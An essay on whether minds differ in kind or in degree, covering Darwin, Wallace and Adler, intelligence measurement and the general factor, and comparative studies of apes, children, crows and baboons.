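# Whether Intelligence Differs in Kind or in Degree, and What Differences Between Species and Eras Show About What Is Possible

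## What a difference in kind is, and what it takes to measure intelligence

Two minds differ only in degree if they have the same abilities but one has them to a greater extent, and they differ in kind if one has an ability that the other lacks altogether. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly asked which kind of difference separates people from other animals, but the question also arises for people of different eras and for machines. It bears on whether another intelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above apes.

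The modern debate starts from Charles Darwin's claim in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference between human minds and those of the higher animals, though great, "is certainly one of degree and not of kind". To show how great it was, he imagined an ape that could judge its own case and would admit that it could plan to rob a garden and crack nuts with stones, but had never thought of shaping a stone into a tool, let alone solving a mathematical problem. He argued that the difference was still one of degree because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in other animals, at least in an early form. He also argued that every human infant develops the higher powers gradually, and that nobody can name the age at which it begins to think abstractly.

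Darwin conceded that self-consciousness and abstraction might belong to people alone. If so, he suggested, they may be incidental results of other faculties that had advanced very far, mainly through the long use of language.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, had dissented a year earlier in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He started from the principle that selection preserves only what helps its possessor at the time, so it cannot prepare an organ for later use. He put the average brain sizes of apes, of the peoples he called savages and of Europeans in the proportion 10 to 26 to 32. Yet he thought that hunting and gathering required little more of the mind than an animal's life does, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. He also thought that early people had no use for the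 abstract notions of number and form that make geometry possible. Wallace concluded that a "superior intelligence" had guided human development.

The argument depends on the premise that foragers need to think very little. Wallace based this premise on a comparison of their hunting methods and shelters with those of jaguars and orangutans, which is a poor guide to what a hunter has to know. He also interpreted his skull measurements, some of them from very few specimens, according to the racial rankings of his day. Still, he allowed that selection could favor justice and benevolence within a tribe. He also held that every human group has the higher faculties, at least latently, and disagreed with Darwin about what could have produced them. Some later summaries make his position broader than it was. In *What are Animals* (2007), a critique of anthropomorphism in psychology, Wynne writes that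 Wallace saw no relevance of evolution to human psychology.

### Adler's three differences

Whether one mind has something that another lacks is a separate question from what explains the difference. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed a vocabulary for these questions in a 1967 book. His critic Judith Economos, also a philosopher, gives the most exact statement of his definitions in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). By his definitions, two things differ in degree when both have a property that comes in amounts, such as warmth or speed, and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a property that does not come in amounts, such as being an odd number, and the other lacks it.

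One such property is enough to establish a difference in kind. Adler (2020) points out in *Intellect*, a reprint of one of his later books, that further properties make an observer surer of the difference but don't make it larger. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree in many other respects. This is a problem for part of Darwin's method, because a long list of shared faculties does not rule out a difference in kind. To rule it out, one would have to show that no faculty is missing.

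Adler then divided differences in kind by their explanation. Ice will bear a person's weight and liquid water will not, but the two are the same substance, and their molecules differ only in how much they move. Water is rigid when this motion is below a certain amount and flows when it is above it. Adler called such a difference in kind superficial. More generally, when only one of two things has some all-or-nothing property *Q*, they differ superficially in kind if one has more than a critical value *c* of some amount *P*, the other has less, and this is enough to explain why only one has *Q*. They differ radically in kind if no such threshold explains the difference, even if a certain amount of *P* is necessary for *Q*.

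Adler admitted that he could not give an example of a radical difference in kind elsewhere in nature. He expected that someone would find an underlying difference in degree in any case he named. If the human mind were such a case, it would be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature".

He also described a merely apparent difference in kind, which is a large difference in degree that looks like a gap because the intermediate cases are missing. The gap between people and chimpanzees could be partly of this sort, since the intermediate species are extinct.

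These terms separate two claims in Darwin's position. He claimed a difference in degree, which may look like one in kind, where he found early forms of a faculty in other animals. He also granted that abstraction might be a by-product of other highly advanced faculties, which is close to a superficial difference in kind, though he did not call it a difference in kind. He ruled out a radical difference in kind, which was roughly Wallace's position.

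Economos admired the book but doubted that its central notion, difference in kind, could show much. In the textbook examples the missing property is necessarily missing, since an even number could not have been odd. Animals do not lack speech by that sort of necessity. She observed that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference in kind between two species may not be deep. The definition of a radical difference in kind applies too widely. Every physical object has a position in space and time that no other object shares, so under that definition every object differs radically from every other. Adler would have to restrict which properties count.

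Her most useful objection is that whether something counts as a difference in kind may depend on the model used to describe it. Physicists define temperature for a gas but not for a single molecule, so the seemingly radical difference between having a temperature and having none may come from the definition. Research on animals has the same ambiguity. In *why are we so odd*, Penn ranks reasoning tasks by how many relations they involve, which suggests a difference in degree, but holds that only humans have the mental system for the upper ranks.

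### The conversational test

Adler believed that people differ from other animals in kind, and radically so. His evidence was language. In *The difference it makes*, from a lecture series at the University of Chicago, Adler (1966) said that the one distinguishing fact on which he had found no serious dissent among scientists was that only humans make sentences. He thought that speech depends on concepts. A rat that has learned to look for food near triangles reacts the same way to similar shapes in front of it, while a person who has the concept of a triangle also understands what triangles are when none are in sight.

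From there he argued that something in the mind is immaterial. He held that concepts are universal, since the concept of a triangle covers all triangles, while everything physical is particular. He concluded that concepts cannot exist in a brain, and that the brain is necessary but not sufficient for thought. Economos replied that a brain can use a particular state to think of a universal, just as a speaker uses particular sounds to utter an abstract word. That seems right, because Adler confuses what a thought is about with what the thought consists of.

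Adler also named an observation that would prove him wrong. Adler (2004), in *The Challenge to the Computer*, a reprint of material from the 1967 book, takes up René Descartes's challenge to his opponents to build a machine that could converse as freely as people do. The mathematician Alan Turing had turned this challenge into a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, both of which may lie, and tries to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if the interrogator can do no better than guess. Adler added the condition that the builders may not script the answers. The machine may start with what Turing called infant programming, but it must learn the language. It does not have to work the way a brain does.

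Adler reasoned that if such a machine succeeded, matter would be enough for conceptual thought and the human difference would be superficial, because the machine's builders would know that they had put only material parts into it. He dismissed the objection that something immaterial had slipped in as a resort to ghosts or pixies. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), the text of a 1967 lecture, Adler explains that success would be decisive, while repeated failure would only make a radical difference more probable. He expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years. Two decades later, in *Intellect*, he still thought success "highly improbable" and promised to admit his error if it came.

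In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with five-minute conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. The model had learned its English from text, and nobody had scripted its replies. In 2026 stronger systems hold conversations for hours on almost any subject.

This comes close to settling the matter against Adler on his own terms. A defender could demand a longer game, since Adler also spoke of a lengthy conversation. Or the defender could object that the machine learned its fluency from human writers, though children also learn to talk from people who already can.

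The result shows less than Adler expected, though. Conversational machines are evidence against an immaterial mind, but they do not show that chimpanzees and people differ only in degree. Adler treated "matter suffices" and "a threshold in some amount explains it" as the same conclusion, but the first can be true without the second. People might converse because their brains have some arrangement of parts that other brains lack, and that no amount of extra chimpanzee brain would produce. Such a difference would be wholly material and still not superficial in Adler's sense. He partly recognized this in *Intellect*, where he mentioned what he took to be a speech area found only in the human brain, asked whether it would make the difference radical, and declined to answer.

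### What a scale requires

To say that two minds differ in degree is to say that they have different amounts of something, which raises the question of how to measure it. Wallace considered two possible measures, brain volume and examination marks. He noted from Francis Galton's work that the best mathematics students often scored more than thirty times as many marks as those at the bottom of the honors list. He guessed that a ratio of a thousand to one would not express the difference between a good mathematician and someone who counts only to five.

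But scoring thirty times the marks doesn't mean having thirty times the ability, because the ratio depends on how many easy questions the exam includes. If the examiners had added a few dozen more, the ratio between the same students' marks would have been much smaller.

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by the kinds of statements their numbers can support. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, so any rescoring that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps in the numbers also mean equal differences in the thing measured. Statements like Wallace's, that one mind has so many times the power of another, require a true zero as well as equal intervals, as scales of length and weight have.

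The distinction matters when comparing gaps between minds. Suppose three minds solve 10, 20 and 40 puzzles in an hour. The gap between the middle and top minds is twice the gap between the bottom and middle minds when measured in puzzles, but the two gaps are equal when measured in doublings. If the minds are scored by minutes per puzzle, their scores are 6, 3 and 1.5, and the lower gap is larger. All three scorings rank the minds in the same order. If the scale is only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer one scoring over another, and the question of whether an ape is further from a child than a child is from Isaac Newton has no answer.

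The scale for intelligence test scores is a convention. Testers rank a person among people of the same age, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 percent of people that age. The equal spacing between points comes from the choice of a bell curve. Because the scale compares people only with other people, it has no true zero and can't be used to score a crow.

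In the tests' favor, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. The single dimension behind this pattern is called the general factor. In a simple model, each person's result on test *i* is the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>*g* and a remainder peculiar to that test, where *g* is the person's standing on the general factor and λ<sub>i</sub>, the loading, is how strongly the test reflects that factor. If the remainders are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

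One can then work backward from the correlations to the loadings. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, tests 1 and 3 at 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56. The square of test 1's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56, or 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same method gives loadings of 0.8 for test 2 and 0.7 for test 3. The common factor therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variation on test 1, 64 percent on test 2 and 49 percent on test 3. A score for general ability gives more weight to tests with higher loadings. With only three tests, one can nearly always find loadings that reproduce the correlations exactly, so checking whether one factor fits takes four or more tests.

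A general factor describes how members of a population vary, so it is of limited use for comparing species. If every healthy adult can speak a language, that ability adds nothing to the factor, even though it may be what separates people from chimpanzees. The factor also does not prove a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that many small independent abilities would produce the same correlations if each test drew on many of them and different tests shared some.

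Without a common population, someone has to choose the weights. The invented scores below are out of ten, and the last three columns give weighted averages.

| Mind | Memory for places | Tool problems | Analogies | Equal weights | Memory counts 60% | Analogies count 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | **6.6** | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | **6.0** | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.0 | **7.2** |

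Each of the three minds ranks first under one of the weightings, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer any of them. Wynne recalls that Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, had already allowed in 1894 that an animal might have some faculty to a higher degree than people do. One can try to set the weights by a principle, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do in a formal measure that gives simpler environments more weight, but one must then defend the principle.

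The choice of weights and scales doesn't affect the ranking when one mind beats another on every test. If the tests were extended to allow such scores, a mind that scored 10, 8 and 11 would beat A, B and C on all of them. It would therefore rank above them under any positive weights, even if the scales were only ordinal. So "more intelligent" can have a definite meaning for some pairs of minds but not for others.

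### Persons and things

Adler cared about this distinction because he thought human equality depended on it. In his 1966 lecture, he argued from two premises. The first is the moral principle that persons deserve a respect that things do not, and that nobody may enslave them, eat them or use them merely as means. The second is the factual claim that people are persons and other animals are things. Being a person is not a matter of degree. If nature contains only differences in degree, he reasoned, the line between persons and things disappears, leaving only a scale on which some people rank higher than others. In the 1967 lecture, he imagined an elite, correctly identified by scientific tests, deciding in an emergency to exterminate the lower half of mankind. He asked what would be wrong with that in principle if superiority in degree justifies how people treat cattle.

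He knew some would reply that people are entitled to favor their own species, but he called this a rationalization, since a slaveholder can rationalize just as easily. He also reported the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's less demanding account, in which a person is anyone with whom one can enter into meaningful discourse. A dolphin or a robot might qualify, while a newborn child would have to qualify by its potential to take part in such discourse later.

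The other reply is that intellect does not confer moral standing. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer based *Animal Liberation* (1975) on the same idea. Darwin, too, counted sympathy with "all sentient beings" among the noblest human virtues. If standing rests on sentience, the capacity to feel, then Adler's elite has no case, because people who reason badly suffer no less. But cattle then have moral standing too, which Adler's second premise denied. The two replies also differ on machines. Adler expected that any machine able to pass his test would feel neither pleasure nor pain. Such a machine could be a person by Sellars's criterion but would have no interests by Singer's.

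## Chimpanzees, crows and children on common tests

Darwin compared the minds of animals and people mostly through anecdotes from naturalists, travelers and zookeepers. Giving animals and people the same problems is a better way to find out whether their minds differ in degree. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave one set of tests to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries (average age ten), 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care center (average age six) and 105 German children aged two and a half. The researchers chose children this young because they had been talking for about a year but could not yet read or calculate.

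The researchers wanted to decide between two accounts of human evolution. According to the first, the human brain, about three times the size of an ape's, does everything better, so children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. According to the second, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. Young children should then outperform apes on social tasks but still be about level with them on physical ones.

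The battery had 16 tasks and took each participant three to five hours. In the physical tasks, participants tracked a hidden reward as it moved, chose the larger of two amounts, used a noise to work out where food was, or fetched something with a stick. In the social tasks, they copied a solution they had just watched, used a person's signals to find a reward, followed someone's gaze, or worked out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

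| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but the results on single tasks are more mixed. Children did reliably better than chimpanzees on nine tasks and chimpanzees did better on three, with no reliable difference on the other four. The chimpanzees were better at following a reward that changed places (70 percent against 57) and much better at using a stick (74 against 23). The children were better at finding food by sound (85 against 61). Whether children or chimpanzees rank first overall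 therefore depends on how one weights the tasks. Chimpanzees rank above orangutans under almost any weighting, because they scored higher on 14 of the 16 tasks and at most two points lower on the others.

The averages also depend heavily on a few trials. Each participant had only one trial with the stick, and without it the children lead on causality by 80 to 63 and on the physical tasks as a whole by 73 to 67. The social learning score comes from three trials of one task, and without it the children's social lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. The physical tie and nearly half of the social gap therefore come from 4 of the 113 trials in the battery. Equal differences in the percentages also don't necessarily mean equal differences in ability, because a participant could get a third or half of the answers right by guessing on some tasks and none on others.

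Herrmann and colleagues noted that the children did better on every causality task except the one that involved a stick. They acknowledged that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected that human testers put apes at a disadvantage, especially in social tasks. The children dealt with their own species, sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. In a reply printed with their letter, the original team pointed out that most of these handicaps also applied to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did well. The one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference, and the children had been shyer than the apes in a separate temperament test. The team added that apes are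 good social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. If so, the most striking result is weaker evidence, because the scores of 86 and 10 percent partly measure a preference for copying.

The comparison also depends on age. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study by Victoria Wobber and colleagues, who compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. Children and apes did equally well on physical tasks at two, but then the children improved and the apes did not. If the original team had tested four-year-olds, they would probably have found the children ahead on both physical and social tasks, though perhaps still by more on the social ones.

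Even closely related species differ in their cognitive skills. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found that bonobos did better on theory of mind and chimpanzees on tools and physical causes. Apes also have some of the social skills that children have. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where it was. On these tasks apes and children seem to differ in degree, as Darwin expected. But a set of tests given to every species can include only tasks that all of them can attempt, so it leaves out speech and arithmetic, where a difference in kind would be most likely to appear.

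### Ayumu's memory for numerals

On one task a chimpanzee seemed to do better than adult humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, trained three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the final test, five numerals appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The shortest exposure leaves no time to look around the screen. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals, which guessing would get right about once in 120 tries.

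Nine university students took the same test. They became less accurate as the exposure got shorter, and so did Ai, the best of the mothers. Her young son Ayumu did equally well at all three exposures, with about 79 percent correct at the shortest, and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than human adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it.

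But each student had only one session of 50 trials, while Ayumu had practiced for a long time. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched him after practice. Two more people, trained by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson in 2010, got 93 and 97 percent right on the hardest version, according to *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013). The original result also depended on one animal, since Ai scored below the students' average.

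In *Primate Memory* (2021), Matsuzawa replied that nobody, even with practice, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. In the nine-numeral test, the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. People can usually complete it if they first study the screen for ten to twenty seconds, so his remaining claim is mainly about speed. He suggests that our ancestors lost a chimpanzee-like memory as they gained language. The trained volunteers' performance is evidence against a complete loss, but it doesn't rule out a difference in speed.

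Read and colleagues argue that chimpanzees can hold about two items (±1) in working memory, compared with about seven (±2) for people. Part of their evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees crack nuts with two loose stones. About a quarter of them never learn to combine anvil, nut and hammer, even though they watch others do it every day. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as anvils and don't have to be kept in mind, all of them learn.

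The estimate is less certain than the pattern because it assumes that a task requires as much working memory from an ape as from a child, and it excludes Ayumu's feat on the ground that he used a kind of photographic image. If the estimate is right, though, the apes' memory limit is a good example of what Adler called a superficial difference in kind. An animal that can hold only two items in mind cannot carry out a sequence of three at all, and this inability comes entirely from the number of items it can hold.

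### Macphail's null hypothesis

The students' low scores reflected a lack of practice. In the 1980s Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, argued that every reported difference in intelligence between animal species might likewise reflect something other than intelligence. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) surveyed experiments and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intellect, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. He proposed to assume that there is none, even between a goldfish and a chimpanzee, until someone shows one, and called this the null hypothesis. He did see a difference in kind between humans and other vertebrates, and attributed human superiority to an inborn device for acquiring language that no other species has.

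His argument depends on what he called contextual variables. An animal may fail a test because it sees poorly, has no hands or doesn't care for the reward. Experimenters cannot remove these influences by treating all species alike, because it makes no sense to say that a fish and a rat are equally hungry. They can only repeat the test with different levels of hunger, different rewards and so on, and see whether the animal still fails. This takes so long that few have done it.

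The history of one experiment shows why he was cautious. When the reward for rats running down an alley dropped from 256 food pellets to 16, they ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish did not swim more slowly when their reward dropped from 40 worms to 4. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, and that fish only link a stimulus to a response.

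Bitterman later found that goldfish can link features they have seen together, which he had thought only animals like rats could do. The fish first saw pairs of features, such as a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green, and then learned which color brought food. Afterward they learned faster which line brought food if that line had appeared with the rewarded color. Rats do not always slow down when a reward shrinks. For example, they do not slow down in a runway when the experimenter weakens a sugar solution.

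Macphail also pointed out that one species' success at a task is never evidence that another species lacks the ability. Chimpanzees move a box under a hanging banana and climb on it, and many took this as a sign of insight. Robert Epstein and colleagues then trained pigeons in the separate skills it required, and the pigeons solved a version of the same problem. Showing that chimpanzees are superior requires a task that pigeons fail under all reasonable conditions.

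This makes the null hypothesis very hard to refute. Only a species' failure on a task counts against it, journals seldom publish failures, and a defender can always suggest another contextual variable. Macphail also declined to define intelligence before the evidence had been gathered, so he gave no firm rule for what counts as context. Herrmann and colleagues found that apes and children who were better at holding back an impulse also did better on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees have more of this self-control than orangutans, which is evidence against Macphail if self-control is part of intelligence, but just another variable to remove if it is context.

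In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail considered two other explanations for the lack of proven differences. Researchers might have exaggerated the role of context, or each species' way of learning might be too specialized for its habitat to be compared with any other's. He thought the evidence for both was weak, since so many species learn arbitrary laboratory tasks unlike anything in their habitat.

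Since then researchers have found much stronger evidence against Macphail's hypothesis, a good deal of it from birds. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reason that contextual variables should distort comparisons more when two species are distantly related, because their senses and habits differ more. Yet great apes, crows and parrots all succeed at several tasks that closer relatives of each fail. All three can follow a reward hidden inside a container as it moves behind a series of screens. Lemurs fail this task but succeed when the reward stays in view during the move, so poor eyesight or low motivation probably doesn't explain their failure.

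New Caledonian crows have planned three steps ahead, using one tool to get a second and the second to get food, with each step out of sight of the others. Others learned which size of paper fitted a vending machine and later tore pieces of that size from memory. These feats are hard to explain by simple association, which Macphail thought might be enough. By his own rule, though, a crow's success does not show that a pigeon could never do the same.

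The pattern of success and failure makes it likely that nonhuman species differ in degree. Even when two species can be trained to reach the same result, one may succeed only under narrow conditions and the other under nearly any. Macphail would attribute this difference to context, but needing less help is much of what people mean by being more intelligent. The case that nonhuman species differ from one another in kind is weaker, since researchers have mostly looked for abilities that only humans have.

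### A general factor in other animals

If species differ in the amount of something, it could be a general ability like the one that intelligence tests reveal in people. This raises two questions, whether individuals that do well on one task tend to do better than others of their species on other tasks, and whether species that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik concluded in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) that studies of individual differences in rodents and primates are consistent with a general factor, but that researchers still have to show that it reflects reasoning ability. Flaim and Blaisdell report signs of one in pigeons too, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). The results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann's team later analysed individual chimpanzees' scores and found that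 one factor could not account for them, according to *A Modular Mind* (Federica Amici and colleagues, 2012). But William Hopkins and colleagues, who gave 13 of the battery's tasks to 99 chimpanzees, found a general dimension in 2014 and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it.

The most systematic estimate comes from a 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues, which found an average of 0.185 across 555 correlations between cognitive measures in nonhuman animals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If a general factor influenced all tasks equally, each task would have a loading of about 0.43, the square root of 0.185, and the factor would account for less than a fifth of the variation on each task. According to Flaim and Blaisdell, the general factor accounts for about half of the variation in people.

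This seems to conflict with *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, which puts the typical share in animal and human studies at around 40 percent. Much of the conflict comes from the method. Many animal studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, including variation peculiar to one task. For *n* tasks that all correlate at *r*, the first component captures a share of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.185, that is 35 percent. Even five unrelated tasks would give 20 percent, and in a small sample chance correlations would push the figure higher. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that such work typically involves fewer than 20 animals. It also mentions three earlier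 projects in which 26 of 45 correlations were below 0.25.

The true correlations may be higher than Poirier's average. An animal's score on a handful of trials is partly luck, and luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, which lowers the correlation between scores. If repeating each test gave scores that correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to 0.37 between the underlying abilities. A weak general factor in many species therefore seems more likely than none.

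A general factor only describes variation within a population, so comparing species takes separate evidence. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published experiments on primates and found that some groups, above all the great apes, did better across many kinds of task. The pooled experiments included no social tasks and no humans, as Herrmann and colleagues observe. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) instead counted reports of behavior such as innovation, tool use and deception in 62 primate species, and found that one factor accounted for more than 65 percent of the variation. Such counts depend on what observers notice and publish, although the team corrected for how much attention each species had received.

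Species differ less on the shared battery. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave it to baboons and macaques for *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012). Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on spatial tasks and tool use, but not on any of the social tasks. Claudia Fichtel and colleagues found in 2020 that three species of lemur did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but equally well on the social ones. Apes may have little social advantage over lemurs, or the social tasks may be too hard for all these species to reveal a difference. Average scores were near 35 percent, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

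### Brain size and neuron counts

In 2007 Deaner's group reported that overall brain size predicted a primate's rank on cognitive tests better than brain size relative to body size. This fits the view that larger brains give animals more ability. But brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, the cells that process signals.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining those that come from neurons, and counting a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning. A typical primate brain of the same weight should have about 93 billion neurons, and a rodent brain only about 12 billion. By this measure, the human brain is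 a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain, which favors Darwin's view over Wallace's.

Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) found that crows and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a capuchin monkey's about 52, yet each has a little over a billion neurons in the cortex or its bird equivalent. Crows' small brains are therefore no reason to doubt reports that they are clever.

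Neuron counts are at best a rough guide to intelligence. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Simone Pika and colleagues tested eight young ravens on an adapted version of the primate battery. By four months, the ravens did about as well as adult apes on quantities, causality and all the social scales. Chimpanzees have roughly 6 billion cortical neurons, about five times as many as ravens. Orangutans have about 9 billion, according to estimates from Herculano-Houzel's group, yet they did worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion, more than twice the human number.

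The children in the original study are an even clearer exception. People form nearly all their cortical neurons before birth, so a child of two and a half already has about as many as an adult and well over twice as many as a chimpanzee, but the children only tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Whatever the additional neurons make possible takes years of growth and learning to appear.

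## Whether only humans can reason about relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make the best-developed modern case that people have an ability other animals lack altogether. They argue that many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but only humans reason about relations in the abstract. They think this difference underlies grammar, analogy, the idea of hidden causes and the understanding of other minds.

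A first-order relation holds between things, as when one stone is heavier than another, and a higher-order relation holds between relations. Relational matching is the usual test of whether animals can reason about higher-order relations. An animal that sees the pair AA must then choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. The animal has to match sameness with sameness and difference with difference, because neither choice contains an object it has just seen. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of this test.

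Penn and his coauthors think that an animal can pass the test without understanding any higher-order relation. The two objects in AA have the same role, so an animal can treat their sameness as a feature of the whole display. In "John loves Mary" the two people have different roles, and swapping them changes the meaning. Role-based reasoning keeps a role, such as lover, separate from whoever fills it. A preschool child can use it to see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

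"Darwin's Mistake" compares animals with a physical symbol system, a machine that builds complex symbols out of simpler ones and handles them by rules that depend only on how the symbols are arranged. From "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C," such a machine can infer that A is taller than C, and it can do the same for any relation that works this way. Some animals draw similar inferences in narrow settings. After male cichlid fish had watched A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E, they spent more time near D, the weaker fish, than near B. But nobody has shown that a fish can reason this way about anything except rivals.

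### Baboons, Sarah and the trap tube

Joël Fagot and colleagues taught relational matching to two baboons and two people with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. They then reduced the sample to two icons. The people did as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

Penn and colleagues explain this by the variety in each display, which researchers measure as entropy. Identical icons have an entropy of zero, and *n* different icons have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> *n*. The contrast between "same" and "different" is therefore 4 bits with 16 icons but only 1 bit with two. An animal that judged variety would still recognize two identical icons as the same but would become unsure about two different ones, as the baboons did. It could also match displays by choosing the one with about as much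 variety as the sample. In another study, baboons learned to treat two objects as the same if both were food or both were not. They had already passed a test of visual sameness and learned to sort food from other objects, but they still needed an average of 14,576 more trials, so they do not seem to have carried over a general idea of sameness.

The best evidence for analogy in an animal comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could judge whether a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also completed analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting changes. She treated a change of color and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, and Sarah had handled those objects so often that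 it is hard to know what she had learned about them.

The trap tube tests causal understanding. An animal must use a stick to push food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned the task after about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and couldn't catch the food, the monkey still avoided it. Three of seven adult chimpanzees also learned the task, and none of them treated the harmless hole differently from the working trap. Children aged three and older can solve the original problem in a few trials.

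The upside-down tube is weak evidence, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. Francisco Silva and colleagues found in 2005 that human adults often avoid it too. A test with rooks is more informative. Seven of eight rooks learned to choose between a working trap and a harmless one, but only one of the seven still succeeded when new tubes lacked the visual cues they had learned. No rook succeeded on the new tubes in a repetition with other rooks.

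The baboon and rook experiments show that the animals relied on simpler cues. In many of the other cases, Penn and his coauthors show only that a simpler strategy would have been enough, which is weaker evidence that the animals lacked the ability.

### Degree, threshold or new part

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's abstract describes a discontinuity "in the degree to which" humans and animals approximate a symbol system. In the commentary *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) asked how they could argue for a difference in kind and then call it one of degree. They replied in *Darwin's triumph* (2008) that both descriptions are true at different levels: species differ in how closely the form of their mental representations approximates a symbol system, and this produces a difference in the kinds of reasoning they can do.

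That reply describes what Adler called a superficial difference in kind, in which an ability appears once an underlying quantity passes a threshold. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt classified their position this way in his commentary. They rejected the label "superficial" because human brains differ from other brains in more than one continuous quantity, and "radical" because they don't believe in an immaterial ingredient.

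Their statements fit different parts of Adler's scheme. They write that if every organism that ever lived were still alive, there would be no significant discontinuity. That would make the gap merely apparent in Adler's sense. Elsewhere they propose that evolution added a new system to the one people share with other animals. If the older system could not do what the new one does, however much it was expanded, the difference would literally meet Adler's definition of radical, though it would be entirely material.

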